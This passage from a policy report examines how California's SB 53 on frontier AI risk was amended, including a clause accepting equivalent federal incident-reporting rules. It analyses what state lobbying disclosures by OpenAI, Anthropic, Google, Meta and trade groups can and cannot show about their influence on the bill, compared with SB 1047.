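The groups wanted a test based on what models can do, which could have covered more small developers and exempted some large models. Such a test would have been closer to the Working Group's thinking but harder to apply, since a company can count computing operations more easily than it can measure how dangerous a model is. The Working Group also wanted the state to be able to update its thresholds quickly, or replace them. The bill provided for this mainly through the Attorney General's power. The groups had opposed that power, partly because it was tied to developers' size and partly because they thought the decision belonged to the Legislature.

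At the committee's hearing on 11 September, its vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked whether dangerous actors with less than $500 million in revenue would go unnoticed. Wiener replied that he did not want to give startups the same duties as Google, Meta or OpenAI, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). After Newsom signed the bill, CCIA's *California’s Legislative Push for Tech Regulation* (2025) repeated the objections about size and about companies that modify other developers' models.

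### The clause on equivalent federal rules

Another change may reflect OpenAI's letter of 11 August, in which Lehane asked for federal and international commitments to count as compliance. The September version lets companies choose a federal standard instead. The 16 July version did not, though it yielded to federal law where federal law overrode it, so the clause was added in the weeks around OpenAI's letter. The committee's summary of the 2 September version does not mention the clause. This is only weak evidence that it was added later, because the same summary described the fines as unspecified, which had been out of date since July.

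Under the clause, the Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation naming a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. If it fails to follow that standard, it violates California's law. The office must withdraw the regulation if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

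The clause leaves out the EU code, and it falls short of OpenAI's request in other ways:

- It applies only to incident reports, so a developer's other duties remain.
- An agreement between one company and a federal agency is not a law, regulation or guidance document, so OpenAI's commitment to CAISI would not qualify.
- A developer has to meet the federal standard, while OpenAI had asked for credit for signing up.

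The September version added one other reference to outside standards, a requirement that large developers describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. OpenAI can cite the EU code in that description, but doing so does not exempt it from any requirement.

The timing makes it plausible that OpenAI influenced the clause, especially since Lehane wrote to Newsom, whose staff took part in the negotiations. But Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz also preferred national rules, and accepting equivalent federal rules is an obvious way to address that preference. The letter alone is not enough to show that OpenAI won the clause.

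### The evidence on who caused the changes

The committee wrote that Wiener had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Adam Billen, Encode's vice president of public policy, told the committee at the 11 September hearing that the last amendments came from negotiations with "the Governor's admin and stakeholders". Wiener also said he had worked intensively with stakeholders, including the administration.

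These accounts are compatible, and both sides had reason to know what had happened. But the committee gave one reason for all 13 changes and did not link any of them to a particular opponent. "Stakeholders" could mean companies, trade groups, academics or the bill's own supporters. Newsom's staff had special leverage because he could veto the bill, and they may have made their own requests or passed on what companies had told them. Only dated drafts or correspondence could show who asked for each change.

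The letters also do not show who persuaded Wiener to drop the audits and the $10 million fine, the largest concessions. The trade groups wrote on 12 July, four days before the committee approved those provisions, so they could not have been asking him to remove them. He had already done so by the time of their September letter. Someone may have objected in between, and the committee had recorded concerns in July that there were too few qualified AI auditors.

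Some changes may have had little to do with lobbying. For example, incident reports now go to the Office of Emergency Services instead of the Attorney General. In July the committee had asked whether the Attorney General could respond quickly enough to an emergency. The state's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, had also estimated that the July arrangements would cost it $2 million a year after the first year, which it said it could not absorb.

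The hearing identified a few more of the parties involved but did not explain the amendments. Emily Pappas of Niemela Pappas and Associates, an outside firm, spoke in support of the bill for Anthropic. Representatives of CalChamber, TechNet, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress spoke briefly against it. Dixon asked why the large platforms had not taken a position and said that Wiener had met with them. Wiener replied that he could not speak for them.

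## What the spending reports show, compared with SB 1047

California's lobbying reports cannot show whether companies spent more on SB 53 or on SB 1047, because each company's total covers everything it lobbied on. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's reported spending in Sacramento hardly changed, Google's fell by about two-thirds and Meta's reached a record. Other bills explain the largest changes better than SB 53 or SB 1047 does.

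### Company totals for 2024 and 2025

Most of the annual figures below come from a March 2026 analysis by CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom covering state government. The quarterly figures come from CalMatters (2024). All the figures show spending on lobbying California officials on any subject, and a dash means CalMatters did not report a figure.

| Company | July–September 2024 | All of 2024 | All of 2025 |
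|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | — | Nearly $140,000 | More than $155,000 |
| Anthropic | None reported | None reported | More than $200,000 |
| Google | $10.7 million | More than $11 million | More than $3.5 million |
| Meta | Nearly $366,000 | — | At least $4.6 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz | — | — | $300,000 |

The March 2026 analysis puts Google's 2024 total at about $10 million, which is too low. CalMatters had earlier reported that Google spent an average of $261,000 a quarter in the first half of the year and $10.7 million in the third quarter, for a total of about $11.2 million before October.

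Meta's total for 2024 is missing, but it must have been much smaller than the $4.6 million it spent in 2025. CalMatters described that sum as far more than Meta had spent in any other year since it began lobbying the state in 2010. At its July–September rate, Meta would have spent about $1.5 million over all of 2024.

Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026) gives similar totals for 2025, nearly $5 million for Meta and more than $3 million for Google, and reports that both companies' spending jumped in the second half of the year. That half includes the last weeks of work on SB 53, but neither outlet reports July to September 2025 separately. Their figures therefore don't allow the most useful comparison, between the final quarters of the SB 53 and SB 1047 fights.

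Anthropic reported no state lobbying for 2024, the year Wiener rewrote much of SB 1047 at its request. In 2025 it supported SB 53 and reported more lobbying spending than OpenAI. A company can evidently win changes to a bill without reporting any spending, so Anthropic's rise from nothing to $200,000 may partly reflect hiring lobbyists for work its own staff had done before.

### What OpenAI's total can show

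OpenAI reported spending a little over $155,000 on lobbying in 2025. That total covers all its lobbying for the year, so by its own reports it can't have spent more than that directly on SB 53. The actual maximum is lower, because the total includes spending from October to December, after Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

The same reasoning gives a maximum of nearly $140,000 for SB 1047 in 2024. The maximum rose by about $15,000 in 2025, but OpenAI's spending on Wiener's bills may not have risen. The company could have spent $100,000 on SB 1047 and $20,000 on SB 53, or the reverse, and reported the same totals.

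The totals set upper limits on what each company reported spending to lobby California officials on SB 53. OpenAI's limit is below $200,000. The limits for Meta and Google are $4.6 million and $3.5 million, which are high enough to be consistent with nearly any account of what they did.

Lobbying firms' reports sometimes narrow the range. California Target Book's *AB 1008* page, which tracks a 2024 privacy bill, reproduces state filings that also list SB 1047. From April to June 2024, IBM paid the firm Kahn, Soares & Conway $14,000 for work on SB 1047, three other bills and AI legislation in general. IBM therefore spent at most that much on SB 1047 through the firm that quarter, though it may have spent more in other ways.

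Amazon spent more than $918,000 on state lobbying from July to September 2024, its highest quarterly total on record. At least four of its outside firms listed SB 1047, and Amazon paid them about $192,000 in total. One of the four also listed 18 other bills and the implementation of an existing law. The fees do not show how much of the firms' work concerned SB 1047.

A bill's appearance on a report is weak evidence of recent work on it. Amazon's report for October to December 2024 still listed SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed on 29 September. One of Amazon's lobbying firms, Ballard Partners, charged the same $60,000 as in the previous quarter and described its work in almost identical words. The firm may have had work left over from the veto, or it may have copied the old list.

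### Google and the journalism bills

Google's spending fell from more than $11 million in 2024 to about $3.5 million, but most of the 2024 money went into a fight over journalism. The drop is therefore not good evidence that SB 53 worried the industry less than SB 1047 had.

Assembly Bill 886, by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, would have made large platforms pay California news outlets a fee or negotiate with them for the use of their work. State Senator Steve Glazer estimated that his separate bill would raise $500 million a year from the platforms. According to CalMatters, Google paid $7 million to CCIA and $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association from July to September 2024. Both groups ran television and social media ads against the two bills. In August, Wicks dropped the compulsory fee in exchange for a deal in which Google would help pay for a newsroom fund and an AI accelerator.

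Excluding those two payments, which total $9.75 million, Google spent about $950,000 in that quarter and about $1.5 million in the first nine months of 2024. Another $1 million from October to December would have brought the 2024 figure to about $2.5 million, well below its total for 2025. Google's other lobbying therefore probably rose in the year of the milder AI bill. This comparison is rough because the 2025 total may also include large payments to outside groups, but it is enough to show that the overall drop came from the end of the journalism campaign.

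CalMatters, in its review of 2024 lobbying, attributed Google's spending to both "a media bill and AI regulations". Google did oppose SB 1047, but its report for the quarter covered more than 30 bills, and Wiener thought the company had concentrated on the journalism bills. He said of its work against SB 1047 that "it was not a tidal wave of activity" and that much of it took place online and on social media. His account deserves some weight because he had little reason to play down the opposition to his own bill.

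The payments to CCIA could also mislead anyone searching the filings for spending on SB 1047. CCIA listed 25 bills for that quarter, including both AB 886 and SB 1047. It reported nearly $7.4 million for the whole year, $7 million of it from Google, but nearly all of the money paid for advertisements about something other than SB 1047.

### The other AI bills of 2025

Lobbyists had many other AI bills to work on besides SB 53. The Legislature considered more than 50 bills to regulate AI in the session that began in December 2024, according to CalMatters. Several would have affected ordinary products or employers far more directly than SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk.

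| Bill | What it proposed | Outcome in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1064 | Ban companion chatbots for children unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms | Vetoed |
| SB 243 | Require companion chatbots to identify themselves as AI and have procedures on suicide and self-harm | Signed |
| AB 1018 | Regulate automated systems that make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire | Not passed |
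| SB 7 | Require notice when employers use AI to make decisions about workers | Vetoed |
| AB 410 | Require chatbots to disclose that they are not human | Held in a Senate committee |

*California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, a review of the session by the law firm Jenner & Block, counts SB 7 among the most contested bills. CCIA's account of its work that year covers AB 410, AB 1064 and SB 243.

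AB 1064 is the most likely single explanation for the rise in spending by Meta and Google. Both companies listed the bill on their reports, according to the Daily Journal. It could have kept a whole type of product from children, at a time when Meta's and OpenAI's chatbots had been named in reports and lawsuits about harm to young users. Meta could have spent several hundred thousand dollars on SB 53 without noticeably changing its total, but it had much stronger commercial reasons to spend on AB 1064.

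Its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said in February 2026 that social media companies had spent more than $1 million in the last week of the session on new lobbyists to fight the bill. The Daily Journal found the claim hard to verify but said the annual totals gave it some support.

### Trade groups and the bill's supporters

Trade associations did much of the public work against SB 53, and their reports have the same problem. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, collected these totals from state filings for January to June 2025:

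| Group | Position on SB 53 | State lobbying, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | Oppose | Nearly $200,000 |
| TechNet | Oppose unless amended | Nearly $200,000 |
| CCIA | Oppose unless amended | $60,000 |
| American Innovators Network | Not among the nine listed opponents | $40,000 |
| Common Sense Media | Support | More than $94,000 |

The American Innovators Network is a coalition of startups led by Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator. Lima-Strong noted that all four industry groups had lobbied on AB 1064 and SB 243 "among numerous other tech and AI bills". The figures stop in June, before Wiener expanded SB 53 and the trade groups wrote their letters about it. So they show how active each group was in Sacramento, but very little about the campaign over SB 53.

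No state spending total can be confirmed for the bill's three sponsors, and a comparison between the two sides would need those totals. Adding up the other supporters' spending would not fill this serious gap. SEIU California, a union that supported SB 53, belongs to a much larger lobbying operation than most AI companies had. The Service Employees International Union reported nearly $3.4 million in 2024, about 24 times OpenAI's total, but it took positions on hundreds of bills, so its total doesn't measure its interest in frontier AI.

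Company and association totals also have overlaps and gaps. Google, Apple and Amazon help fund the Chamber of Progress, but a company's own total doesn't include ordinary dues. Google's $7 million payment to CCIA, however, appears in both totals, because Google reported it when it bought the advocacy and CCIA reported it again when it spent the money. CalMatters warned that its statewide total of about $540 million for 2024 counts some money twice for this reason.

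Spending on public campaigns is even harder to trace. The American Innovators Network spent more than $50,000 on over 90 advertisements about California politics on Meta's platforms in about three months of summer 2025. More than two dozen attacked AB 1064, dozens attacked another of Bauer-Kahan's AI bills, and several warned about AI "red tape" in general. TechNet spent roughly $10,000 on advertisements against AB 1064. Lima-Strong found these in Meta's public library of political advertisements, which includes the ads' content, while quarterly lobbying reports show only totals. Andreessen Horowitz's $300,000 may therefore understate its part in the wider campaign against state AI laws.

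### The claim that companies spent millions against SB 53

When Newsom signed SB 53, GovTech reported that some of the industry's largest companies had disliked the bill enough to "pour millions into a last-ditch counteroffensive", and referred to a "massive outpouring of late-session lobbying dollars". It gave no lobbying total, and the only millions it identified were in super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections.

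Reports covering the end of the session were not yet due, and annual figures released later make the claim doubtful for two of the companies the article discusses. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz together reported about $455,000 for all their state lobbying in 2025. Millions in direct lobbying against SB 53 would have had to come mainly from Meta, Google or other companies and associations, and no publicly available figure shows that much spent on the bill.

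The Tech Oversight Project's *Big Tech Buying Influence, Threatening Nonprofits, and … Summoning the Antichrist?* reported that technology companies and their associations spent at least $2.5 million lobbying in Sacramento in the first half of 2025. The group campaigned for AB 1064 and used the figure in an account of that fight. The total is plausible, but it covers lobbying on all bills and ends before the late campaign that GovTech described.

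Technology lobbying probably surged late, given the jump in Meta's and Google's spending after June. Not all of the surge can be attributed to SB 53, because the best-documented part concerned AB 1064. The published totals don't show a separate campaign worth millions against SB 53.

### Election money, behested payments and federal lobbying

The largest sums in accounts of technology companies' influence in 2025 went to purposes other than lobbying. CalMatters found that the industry had spent $39 million on California politics that year, a total that combines campaign money, donations to nonprofits and lobbying, and includes cryptocurrency companies. Meta accounted for nearly $30 million of it. The company put $20 million, about half the industry's total, into a political committee it had created to support candidates who favoured lighter AI regulation.

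Meta says its committee, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, will support state candidates who share the company's policy priorities. It set up a second committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, to support state candidates elsewhere. A legislator might well think about a $20 million election fund when voting on AI bills, even before the fund spends anything. But that pressure would apply to every technology bill, and Meta's contribution was more than four times its reported lobbying spending, so adding the two together would greatly exaggerate what it spent trying to persuade officials.

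Leading the Future, a super PAC, is less directly connected to SB 53 because its money was for influencing elections across the country. The Tech Oversight Project's *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech’s Super PAC Surge* lists Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among those who gave it at least $100 million.

Direct campaign contributions were much smaller. On 13 September 2024, Google gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor. SB 1047 was then awaiting Newsom's decision, but the Legislature had adjourned two weeks earlier, so the contributions came too late to affect any legislator's vote on it. Google may have intended them to win goodwill for later bills or to reward help with earlier ones, but its reasons are not in the filings.

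Behested payments are a separate category, in which an elected official asks a person or organisation to give money to someone else for a charitable, legislative or governmental purpose. According to FPPC's *May 2026 legislative update* (2026), officials must report these payments once a single source has given $5,000 or more in a calendar year. CalMatters' March 2026 analysis includes a $10,000 payment that Google made at Wiener's request. The payment financially connects the bill's author to a company the bill would regulate, and the public has good reason to know about it. But the money did not go to Wiener personally or to his campaign, and the payment alone is not evidence that Google obtained a change to SB 53.

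Federal lobbying figures are the easiest to confuse with California's, because the companies and sometimes the amounts are similar. Google spent $3.6 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). It spent about as much in California in all of 2025. Meta spent $5.8 million on federal lobbying in the same quarter, more than its California total for the whole year.

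The Tech Oversight Project also lists $13.8 million for Meta and $1.7 million for OpenAI in the first half of 2025 in its account of the fight over AB 1064. The group's other newsletter shows that Meta's figure is for federal lobbying, since it compares the company's 86 lobbyists with the number of members of Congress. OpenAI's figure is about 11 times what the company reported in California for the whole year, so the figure cannot be for California lobbying alone.

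Anthropic spent $3.1 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). That was roughly 15 times its California total. It spent more than $3.5 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. Companies that wanted one national standard spent far more on lobbying in Washington than in Sacramento.
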